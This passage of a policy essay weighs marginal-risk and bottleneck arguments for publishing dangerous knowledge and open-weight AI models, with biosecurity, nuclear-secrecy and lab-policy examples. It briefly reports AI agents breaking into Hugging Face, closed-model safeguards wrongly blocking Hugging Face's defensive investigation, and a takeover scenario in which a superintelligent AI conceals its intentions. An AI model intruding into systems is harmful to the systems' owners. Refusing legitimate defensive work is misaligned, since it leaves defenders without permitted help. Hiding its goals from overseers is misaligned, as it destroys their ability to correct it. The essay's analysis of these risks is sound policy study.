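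Governments and companies can also add obstacles after publication. Many DNA suppliers now screen their orders, Canada and other countries have made it a crime to possess the smallpox virus, and governments stockpile vaccines. So a genome could become safer to publish over time. But these protections last only as long as people maintain them. Noyce and Evans say that most biologists do not know WHO's rules on smallpox DNA, and they want people to learn about the risk from such viruses "even centuries hence". Over that time, some governments will probably stop paying for vaccines against a disease nobody sees anymore.

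### What a claim with a time limit would say

Anyone who cites a bottleneck to justify a release should say which input is missing, which attackers lack it, how long they are likely to lack it, and what evidence would show that the obstacle had gone. The time estimate needs a basis, such as a price trend or repeated trials with newer models, and should allow for what people could do with X using later tools. For smallpox, the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 was an early sign, but by then nobody could withdraw the smallpox genome, so people could only strengthen other defences.

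Anyone who makes the claim therefore also has to say what will protect people once the obstacle is gone, and when that protection will be ready. Suppose an obstacle will last five years and an adequate defence will take three years to build. If work starts within two years, the defence will be ready in time. But if the defence takes eight years, people will be unprotected for at least three, even though the bottleneck claim was true on the day of release.

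Withholding X for the first six months would not shorten those three years, because attackers could not have used it then. The developer would have to withhold it until the defence was ready, or at least past the fifth year. A delay of a few months is most useful when attackers could use X at once and defenders need only those months to prepare. This is much closer to the situation in software than in biology.

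## Whether each release can be judged on its own

An obstacle can also disappear because somebody else publishes something. Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers have everything they need except two inputs, A and B. One publisher releases A, and nobody can attack because everyone still lacks B. A year later another publisher releases B, and all 1,000 can attack. Nobody could have attacked with B alone either, so each publisher can truthfully say that its own input was not enough.

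When A came out, the bottleneck claim was true even in its strongest sense, that adding A changes nothing, but only until somebody released B. If there was a 10% chance of that, publishing A enabled 100 attackers in expectation. Calling A harmless without considering what others may publish treats that chance as zero.

### How the order of release moves the blame

If we blamed each publisher for the attackers that its release added, the blame would depend on the order of publication. The publisher of B would get all of it for publishing second, and the publisher of A would get all of it if the order were reversed. In the earlier example where some of the 1,000 people already had either the knowledge or the materials, publishing the knowledge enables 60 people if it comes before the materials and 960 if it comes after them.

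*A Value for n-Person Games* (Shapley, 1953) proposed a way of dividing a joint result that does not depend on the order in which the contributors acted. We list every possible order, work out what each contributor adds in each one, and take the average. A adds nothing in one order and 1,000 attackers in the other, so its share is 500, and so is B's. In the example with knowledge and materials, the shares are 510 for the knowledge and 490 for the materials.

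Now suppose the two releases are substitutes, so that either one is enough, as with two AI models that give attackers the same help. The first release enables all 1,000 people and the second adds nobody, but the Shapley shares are the same as before.

| | First release adds | Second release adds | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs needed | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Either input enough | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

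A publisher most needs to know whether holding back would prevent attacks, and the equal shares don't show this. If attackers need both inputs, either publisher can prevent every attack by holding back, but if either input is enough, a publisher who holds back alone prevents none.

Judging each release on its own can work quite well when attackers need both inputs. If the publisher of B knows that A is public, an honest estimate will be that B adds 1,000 attackers, which is a good reason to withhold it. But the publisher of A has then left somebody else to take the precautions. DNA suppliers, for example, have to screen their orders partly because the genomes of dangerous viruses are public. Sometimes nobody can withhold B. The price of DNA fell because many companies improved their methods, and none of them had to decide whether to make smallpox easier to build.

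### Being part of a cause

A can be a cause of an attack that it could not have brought about alone, though its publisher might deny this. *Causes and Conditions* (J. L. Mackie, 1965) gives the example of a house fire that investigators say was caused by a short circuit. The short circuit would not have burnt the house down if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if there had been a sprinkler in the right place. A fire could also have started without it, for instance if someone had knocked over a lighted stove. The short circuit was still a cause, because it was a necessary part of one set of conditions that together were enough to burn the house down.

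Mackie called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. If an attack used both A and B, each fits this description. Most causes, including those that investigators report, are therefore not enough on their own.

Mackie also thought that we look for causes against a background we take for granted, which he called the causal field. This may be why people blame the latest release. If A has been public for years, they treat it as part of the background and ask what has changed since.

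This account covers too many causes to settle who is to blame. The oxygen in the house was also an INUS condition of the fire, and the attacker's chemistry lessons may have been one for the attack. Nobody blames the teacher, because blame also depends on what a person could foresee and how much good the action did. So Mackie's account denies the publisher an excuse but does not show that publishing was wrong. A publisher who cannot control B still has to estimate how likely B is to appear and what A would then make possible.

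### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

A publisher whose release has close substitutes usually has a different excuse, which is that the release makes no difference. Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would otherwise do the work. Glover thought that people who care about consequences have to take the argument seriously, but that it often leaves out side effects, such as one person's example encouraging others.

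Such side effects are easy to find in publishing. A release can show that a project is feasible, as the horsepox paper did, or push a competitor to respond. People who argue that someone else will publish also tend to leave out when. If a rival would have released the same thing a year later, publishing now gives attackers an extra year, and the earlier comparison of open and closed models suggests that even a few months can matter in cybersecurity.

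Glover separately considered the excuse that one's contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit has done a fraction of the noticeable harm, and it would be wrong to count that fraction as zero.

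One could object that if one bandit stays at home, no villager will feel any better. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends much the same conclusion with a different argument. He argues that if taking enough beans makes somebody noticeably hungrier, then taking some particular bean must make a noticeable difference, and each bandit risks being the one who takes it.

The objection is even weaker for AI models, because a real increase in risk can be too small to notice. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success, would very probably miss a 10% increase. If researchers compared each new model with its predecessor in trials of that size, a long series of models could make attackers much more capable without any trial finding a significant difference.

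However, Glover did not apply his principle where there is an absolute threshold, as in an election, where a vote achieves nothing if the candidate still falls short of a majority. The case of A and B has such a threshold, since having only one of them enables nobody. The publisher of A should therefore consider the chance that B will appear, rather than a fraction of the harm.

### Parfit on shares and groups

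Derek Parfit discussed both kinds of case in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One mistake is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. In one example, a hundred trapped miners can be saved only if four people all stand on a platform, but one of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty other people alone. If that person counted only an equal share of the miners, 25 lives, they would leave to save the fifty, and the hundred miners would die.

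Shapley shares can mislead a publisher in the same way, so they are a bad guide to what to publish, though they may be a fair way to split damages afterwards. Suppose each enabled attacker would kill one person, B is already public, and publishing A would save 700 lives through better medicine. Publishing A would cause 1,000 deaths, but its share of the harm is only 500, so publication looks worthwhile. Now suppose instead that A is a substitute for something already public, and that publishing it would save 300 lives. Publication would cause no additional deaths, but A's share is still 500, so a publisher relying on Shapley shares would withhold it and those 300 people would die.

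Parfit says it is also a mistake to think that an act's effects on people can make it wrong only if it makes someone worse off. Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have killed. Neither shot made a difference given the other, so if we considered only the effects of each act alone, we would have to say that neither X nor Y harmed the victim. Parfit answers that they acted wrongly because together they harmed the victim. Two developers who release equally dangerous models on the same day are in a similar position.

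An obvious reply is that Y cannot control X, so if X is going to shoot anyway, Y saves nobody by not shooting. This hardly matters in a murder, where Y has no good reason to shoot, but it matters more for a developer, who gives up real benefits by withholding a model.

Parfit accepts part of this reply. In a later case, X gives someone a poison that will soon cause a painful death. Y can save another person's life by an act that also kills the victim, immediately and painlessly, and does so only because the victim is already doomed. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly. When people do harm together, he holds responsible the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Here that group is X alone, because Y would not have acted if X had not given the poison.

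This helps a developer who publishes a substitute only because a rival has already published something as dangerous. It helps much less if the developer would have published anyway, and it doesn't cover a developer whose own plans made the rival hurry.

Even developers with the best motives can each judge their own release correctly and still reach a worse outcome than they could have reached together. Suppose two developers care only about the total good and harm to everyone, and each could release a model with benefits worth 3. The models are close substitutes for attackers, so releasing one would cause harm of 6 and releasing both would cause harm of 7. The total is 0 if neither is released, −3 if only one is, and −1 if both are. Each developer should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do, since releasing alone is the worst outcome. If each expects the other to release, both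 will release and end up at −1, when they could have had 0 by holding back. To avoid this, they need an agreement or a reliable way to find out what the other will do.

### Ten small steps

The baseline also moves when each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Suppose developers may publish a model if it gives attackers at most 10% more help than the best model already available, and ten models in a row each give exactly 10% more. All ten may be published, but the tenth gives attackers 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as much help as the best model available at the start.

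The increase in risk could be larger. If an attack has three stages that depend on the model, and each release raises the chance of success at each stage by 10%, the chance of completing all three rises by 33% per release. After ten releases, that chance is about 17 times its original value, provided that success at any stage is not yet nearly certain. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models measured the increase from only one release.

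This can happen even if all ten developers get their figures right, because an accurate comparison with the latest baseline doesn't show whether the series of releases should continue. The baseline may also include a developer's own previous model, so one release helps to justify the next.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Some AI companies take their rivals' conduct into account in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model at either level. But OpenAI says it could adjust these safeguards if another company develops or releases such a model without comparable protection. It reasons that the other company's model would raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve.

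OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It could then adjust its safeguards only if it judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to back up that claim.

Requiring stronger safeguards than the rival's is meant to avoid what OpenAI calls "a race to the bottom on safety", and it would prevent the worst kind, in which companies repeatedly undercut each other. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI were at 90 when a rival released a dangerous model at 40, OpenAI could go down to 41 but not to 40. A rival with the same clause could not then use OpenAI's 41 as a reason to go below 40. Still, the least careful company would determine how far all the others could lower their safeguards. OpenAI must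 also not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but it would measure that increase against a world that already contains the rival's model, so several companies could each make a small adjustment and together make a large one.

In OpenAI's summary of the change, the clause applies if a rival "releases" a high-risk system, but the wording in the framework itself is "develop or release". A model that a rival has developed but not released gives outside attackers nothing unless they steal it, so it is a much weaker reason to relax safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism.

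OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not attach the conditions about public announcement and stronger protection to this judgement. So a rival's carelessness could influence which safeguards count as sufficient even if OpenAI never uses the clause.

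Yet OpenAI measures some capabilities against a fixed baseline. For the High level in biology, it compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, regardless of how much help other models already give. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, keeps this baseline. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a model can reach High by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". If an earlier model has already removed them, it isn't obvious that the next one removes anything.

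The clause may not last long. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 replaces this with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

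Anthropic explained that safety depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

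Under the new policy, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by what it calls marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that its own models add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it does this when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

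These requirements, especially the last, are useful because they would make a rising baseline visible. But they don't include OpenAI's condition that safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. Much also depends on how "unavoidably" is interpreted. In the example with two well-meaning developers, each would treat the other's release as unavoidable, although they could have avoided both.

Anthropic's policy addresses this problem elsewhere. If Anthropic has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to reduce overall risk by at least as much as they do, and to delay if necessary. The two developers in the example need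 this second kind of promise, to be careful if everyone else is. But Anthropic's promise does not apply if even one competitor is careless or has safeguards that nobody can check.

Reactions were mixed, and thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the clauses about competitors and says the company would "strongly consider" such a pause.

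Anthropic is right that a promise to stop, whatever others do, could leave the world less safe, but only if the careful company's research and influence reduce total risk by more than its models add. The company is badly placed to judge that impartially, and every developer would like to think it is the careful one.

Later events suggest that companies have more room for restraint than this argument implies. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI had paused training in August and again in September. Such pauses delay a company by weeks or months, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if caution meant falling permanently behind.

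### Fixed baselines and limits on the total

A simple remedy for rising baselines is to compare every model with the original baseline. If developers could publish only models that gave attackers at most 50% more help than they had at the start, the first four of the ten models would pass (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46) and the fifth would not (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

But a fixed baseline fails in the case of A and B. Compared with a world that has neither, neither one alone adds anybody, so both pass. A fixed baseline would also lead developers to withhold harmless things. In 2036, a model much weaker than everything attackers were already using might still be a great improvement on the tools of 2021, yet withholding it would protect no one. New defences might also have made its capabilities less dangerous by then.

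The alternative is to limit the total risk from all releases. The table compares the three rules, assuming the limit on the total is also 50% above the starting point.

| Case | Latest baseline | Fixed baseline | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, with both needed | B fails | Both pass | B fails |
| Ten steps of 10% | All pass | Fifth fails | Fifth fails |
| Harmless substitute for a dangerous release | Passes | Fails | Passes only with an exception |

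A limit on total risk works best, but it needs an exception for substitutes. Otherwise, developers would have to withhold substitutes that add no risk, because the earlier dangerous release has already used up the allowance. This exception resembles OpenAI's clause about rivals and needs similar conditions to prevent abuse.

A total limit also requires someone to track how much of it has been used. If developers could use it up on a first-come, first-served basis, they would have a reason to rush to publish. Nobody can accurately measure how much each release adds either, as the wide range around Righetti's estimate shows, so a regulator would probably have to base the limit on what models can do in tests.

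A company can apply a fixed baseline to its own models, but it cannot limit other developers' models. Partly for this reason, the leaders of both companies now want common rules. UA.News reports that Amodei argues voluntary measures are not enough and wants a law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, so that careful companies do not suffer commercially. Both proposals would also suit companies that can afford to comply. A national law would not bind developers abroad, who publish many of the best open-weight models.

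## Whether to guard the other inputs instead

Governments could also leave X alone and control whatever attackers are short of. If a lack of materials stops attackers from making a dangerous virus, people can publish papers and AI models freely as long as somebody guards the materials. 1a3orn's comparison with uranium supports this approach, and governments have tried it longest with nuclear weapons.

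### Bomb designs and plutonium

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a bomb without access to secrets. A third joined the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified records, says they could use only public sources and unclassified computer support. They had to communicate with their supervisors in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through facial expressions. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a plutonium design that they considered credible without a test. They had chosen plutonium over an easier uranium design partly because it was a more interesting problem.

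The outcome of this Nth Country Experiment is less certain than people often assume. One of the physicists recalled decades later that a senior colleague had told them the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". But the historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found no evidence in the censored records that the bomb would have worked. Two Livermore reviewers, using better computer codes, got results that differed from the designers' and doubted that anyone could be confident of the yield. The editor of the laboratory's report also put the designers in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and did not think that just any three physicists would have succeeded.

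Three people could at least come close to a working design, but producing the plutonium would have been a far bigger job. According to the National Security Archive, the report estimated that 50 kilograms would require a 200-megawatt reactor and several processing plants. A typical estimate for such a facility was $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. These figures strongly support the claim that plutonium, rather than design information, was the bottleneck.

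The United States nevertheless kept its designs secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covered data both on making weapons and on producing the material for them, according to Physics World. When the Department of Energy released the records of the experiment, it removed the list of public sources that the physicists had used. Anyone could have read those sources, but the department evidently thought the selection was worth protecting, since it would have saved a bomb-maker the work of finding out which ones mattered.

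*Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, in The National Interest, argues that nuclear secrecy does little to prevent proliferation and has stifled public debate about nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive has campaigned for the release of nuclear records and considers nuclear material the main barrier to building a bomb, but it still finds it hard to object to special protection for bomb designs.

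### When one guarded input is enough

The value of keeping designs secret depends on how likely the guards on the material are to fail. Suppose there is a 1% chance over ten years that some group steals enough material for a bomb. The group would have a 50% chance of building a working bomb with a published design and a 20% chance without one. Secrecy then reduces the chance of a working bomb from 0.5% to 0.2%. If the bomb would kill 100,000 people, secrecy saves 300 lives in expectation. It would save 3,000 if the chance of theft were 10%, and none if theft were impossible.

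A second layer of protection is most useful when the first sometimes fails. Guarding a single input may be enough if every route to the attack needs it, if it exists in only a few places, and if honest people can do without it or don't mind asking for permission. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium come close to meeting these conditions. Hardly anyone needs them, and producing them takes a large plant that is hard to hide.

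The second layer must also reduce risk enough to justify the burden it puts on honest users. Keeping a bomb design secret inconveniences few people outside weapons laboratories, whereas keeping virology secret would hold back medicine. A government might therefore reasonably keep nuclear designs secret even if releasing them would add very little risk, yet allow publication of biological research that adds more.

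### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA may be the closest thing biology has to uranium, though laboratories routinely use it for harmless work. When someone orders a sequence, the company can compare it with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and then fill, delay or refuse the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls DNA synthesis companies one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge and the ability to use it.

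Support for screening is unusually broad. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking the US government to make screening compulsory. The letter (GEN, *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*) also asks companies to keep records of orders, so that investigators could trace a threat back to its source even if no single order had looked suspicious.

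Screening of synthetic DNA orders is still far from complete. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that experts think 20% of orders go unscreened, and that nobody formally checks how well companies screen the rest. Some companies skip screening to reduce costs, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack's appeal for regulation from inside the industry, adds that a company that doesn't screen may win the orders that a careful one turns away.

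American policy has also been unstable. The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal funding, but an executive order cancelled that requirement in mid-2025 (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). The government issued a new policy on 5 November 2026. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check both orders and customers. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

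Drew Endy of Stanford called the change real progress, but he and other specialists told Science that it leaves large gaps. Esvelt said it covers only researchers with federal money, although he hopes it will lead companies to screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said it applies only in the United States and leaves out the many benchtop machines that laboratories already own. People can also alter DNA without ordering a new sequence. The agency responsible for the policy did not get enough money to make it work.

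NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that Congress could close the gap for customers who are not federal grantees and already has draft legislation to do so. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Secretary to require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill would not bind foreign companies, and about 34% of the world's providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful that American rules could spread, because foreign companies want access to the American market.

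The 20% of orders that go unscreened may also understate the problem, because attackers can choose where to buy. If 100 attackers picked suppliers at random, about 20 would avoid screening, but all 100 would if they knew which companies don't screen. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, therefore want companies and governments to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. Their targets for 2030 are that more than 80% of companies screen and that 90% of providers recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of companies screened and nine in ten of those caught a given dangerous order, an attacker who chose a company at random would still have a 28% chance of getting it (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1).

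AI could also make screening less effective. Most systems look for similarity to known pathogens, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks different but remains dangerous. Suppose screening stops 90 of every 100 attackers, and a new model helps enough of them avoid it that it stops only 80. The number who get through doubles, even if the model gives them no other help. Anyone who argues for releasing a model because screening will stop attackers has to show that screening will still work once attackers have the model.

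### Limits on data, and RAND's four layers

Another proposal, made by more than 100 researchers in February 2026, would guard an input to the AI models themselves by restricting access to a small part of the biological data that developers use for training. Iraola Iribarren describes the proposal's five tiers in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*. Everyday biological data would remain free for anyone to share. Basic viral sequences would require a login, and the checks would become stricter for data on what makes viruses dangerous to animals and then to people. The strictest checks would apply to data on human viruses altered to be more dangerous, for instance more contagious.

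Some developers already leave out data of this kind. The team behind Evo 2, an open model that can design new genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. But one of the proposal's co-authors said developers have no expert guidance on which data are risky, so they have to guess.

This approach is attractive because a developer can still publish the weights. It suits specialised biological tools better than general chatbots, which are trained on much of the internet, and it works best for data that nobody has published yet. The smallpox genome has been public since 1993, and anyone can train a model on it. Withholding data also protects people only if nobody else trains a similar model on that data.

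Since every one of these controls has gaps, RAND recommends using several. Its August 2026 strategy, from a team under Steph Guerra, has four parts:

- managing access to information, for instance through safeguards on models;
- keeping attackers from getting materials, for instance through DNA screening;
- detecting misuse early through monitoring;
- responding quickly to an attack and working out who did it, which should discourage people from trying.

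The parts are meant for different attackers. Guerra says that safeguards on a model might stop a lone actor but would not slow a state with a weapons programme, though early detection and the threat of being identified might deter one. Using different controls for different attackers seems more realistic than looking for one that stops everybody. But "defence in layers" can be used to justify every control anyone proposes. Axios also notes that restricting what is public could slow science. Guerra's answer is to give legitimate scientists tiered access to the sensitive data, as already happens with some human genome data for privacy reasons.

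Layered controls are also less reliable if one development can weaken several of them at once. Suppose three controls each let through one attacker in ten. If they fail independently, one attacker in 1,000 gets past all three. If everyone who gets past the first also gets past the others, one in ten does. An open-weight model might help the same person understand the biology, avoid a company's monitoring and get round the checks on materials, so the true rate could be closer to one in ten than we would expect from the number of layers.

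### The dispute over open weights in 2026

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first (Fortune, 2026) and 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

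The companies hardly use the bottleneck argument. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to them. They say that closed models are not inherently safe, because outsiders can't see how they fail, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They add that open models let businesses and universities control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier.

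Hugging Face's experience in July gives some support to the point about defence. CBS News reports that the company turned to open-weight models because the safeguards on advanced closed models wrongly flagged its investigation of the break-in as an attempted attack. This shows only that at least one defender needed access it could not get from closed models. The developers of those models could have solved the problem by verifying who Hugging Face was.

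Amodei replied three days later on the website of Anthropic, which had not signed. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He would guard other inputs instead. He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China and to crack down on companies that train their models on the outputs of American models at industrial scale. He mainly wants to stop authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States, but he thinks the chip controls would also indirectly reduce misuse. Khawam (2026) agrees in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after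 developers have lost control of the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

For current and near-future models, Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release, whether the weights are open or closed. He doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and says that in biology, for example, it may help attackers more, but he says that tests should settle the question.

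Tests can't show how many people will misuse a model, or how quickly hospitals and vaccine makers will respond, so testing would settle less than Amodei suggests. His proposal also needs other countries to take part, including China, as he admits. On the other side, the letter asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would come too late for pandemics. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the letter's signatories sell chips, computing or services to people who run open ones.

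### Waiting for a small disaster

The writer Scott Alexander expects open weights to become dangerous but would not try to restrict them yet. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun. He concludes that campaigners should use their limited influence to push for early action only where the first warning would come too late. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

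He puts misuse by criminals in the other category. If criminals use open models to hack people, they might do billions of dollars in damage, and governments would then step in long before the internet collapsed. Most bioterrorists are very bad at carrying out attacks, and the median death toll of the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. Someone might then kill two people with anthrax instead of one, and the government would panic and "ban everything".

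Alexander also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If AI-assisted attacks happen at random, on average once every two years, and AI takes one year to get from the first stage to the second, the chance that the year will pass without a warning is 61%. Alexander answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If it made them four times as frequent, the chance of no warning would fall to 14%. He also expects hacking alone to get people's attention.

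These numbers are invented, but they show that his argument depends on two speeds that nobody knows well. It also depends on investigators recognising the warning. If the attacker had used an open model at home, an attack that killed two people might look like any other.

Even a prompt ban would leave the published weights in circulation. Alexander's plan works best if open models improve in small steps, so that the first disaster happens while the best public model is still fairly weak. If one release were much more capable than earlier ones, or if people found much better ways to use already public models, the ban would come too late. Waiting is more reasonable for hacking, where small attacks are common and easy to notice, than for pandemics.

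He takes the chance partly for political reasons. Supporters of open weights are powerful and sincere, and he thinks a campaign against them would use up all its goodwill and fail. He also takes the benefits seriously. An AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, and he thinks this could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs" if AI becomes central to life.

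### Buying time

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe and that we are not ready to prevent it. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that keeping dangerous models from spreading can only buy time. Although the best model gets more expensive to train every year, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls rapidly. Suppose a model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls by a factor of ten each year. After three years, it would cost $100,000, and a government would have to watch many more people.

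Toner contrasts AI with uranium. She imagines the amount needed for a small bomb falling until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. Controls on uranium would then be oppressive and useless. Nuclear technology did not develop like this, but she thinks AI is developing this way. Her argument also applies to Amodei's chip controls, which she thinks can limit who trains the most advanced models but can't stop someone with eight chips in a basement.

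She would treat the gap between the best closed models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which we know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For biology, preparation could mean screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Delaying open releases lengthens the buffer, and she supports the delays that already happen. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because preparations can start earlier.

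Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by months, and the biological defences on her list could take years. She claims only that her strategy is a better bet than trying to restrict access indefinitely. People who argue for delay therefore need to explain what defenders will do with the time, and those who argue for release can't just assume that defenders have already done it.

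Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile, because everyone depends on those few. They also doubt that developers can build a model that nobody can misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. They would therefore put the main defences elsewhere, such as in filters that catch fraudulent emails.

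This works well for fraud, because a filter can miss some emails and still make the crime unprofitable. It works less well for a pandemic, which could start from a single failure. But resilience, unlike guarding a bottleneck, doesn't require anyone to identify the bottleneck correctly. A stockpile of masks helps no matter which input the attacker lacked, and it also helps in a natural pandemic. Gronvall likewise wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, and considers screening only one measure among many.

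### Comparing benefits as well as risks

Even if DNA screening and the other controls keep the added risk from a release small, the developer still has to compare that risk with the benefits. Suppose that publishing a model hardly better than those already available would save five lives through slightly faster research, but would add a one in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. The added risk amounts to ten expected deaths, so the developer should withhold the model, even though almost anyone would call the risk small.

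A much better model might save 1,000 lives and raise the chance of the same attack by one in 10,000, which amounts to 100 expected deaths. This model is ten times as dangerous as the first, but on these figures it is worth publishing. Some people would give extra weight to avoiding a catastrophe and might decide differently.

Showing that the benefits are greater than the harm proves only that publishing is better than withholding. Developers have other options, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues about open-weight models. They can delay a release while defenders prepare, or give access only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Here is an invented comparison for one model, measured against withholding it:

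| Option | Lives saved | Lives lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | 1,000 | 400 | +600 |
| Release after a year's delay | 850 | 200 | +650 |
| Verified access only | 750 | 30 | +720 |

Full release is much better than withholding, but it is the worst of the three. This ranking depends on how well each option works. If the checks were so slow or strict that verified access saved only 550 lives, its net benefit would fall to 520 and full release would be better. If defenders did nothing useful during the year's delay, the delay might lead to 150 deaths and prevent few of the attacks.

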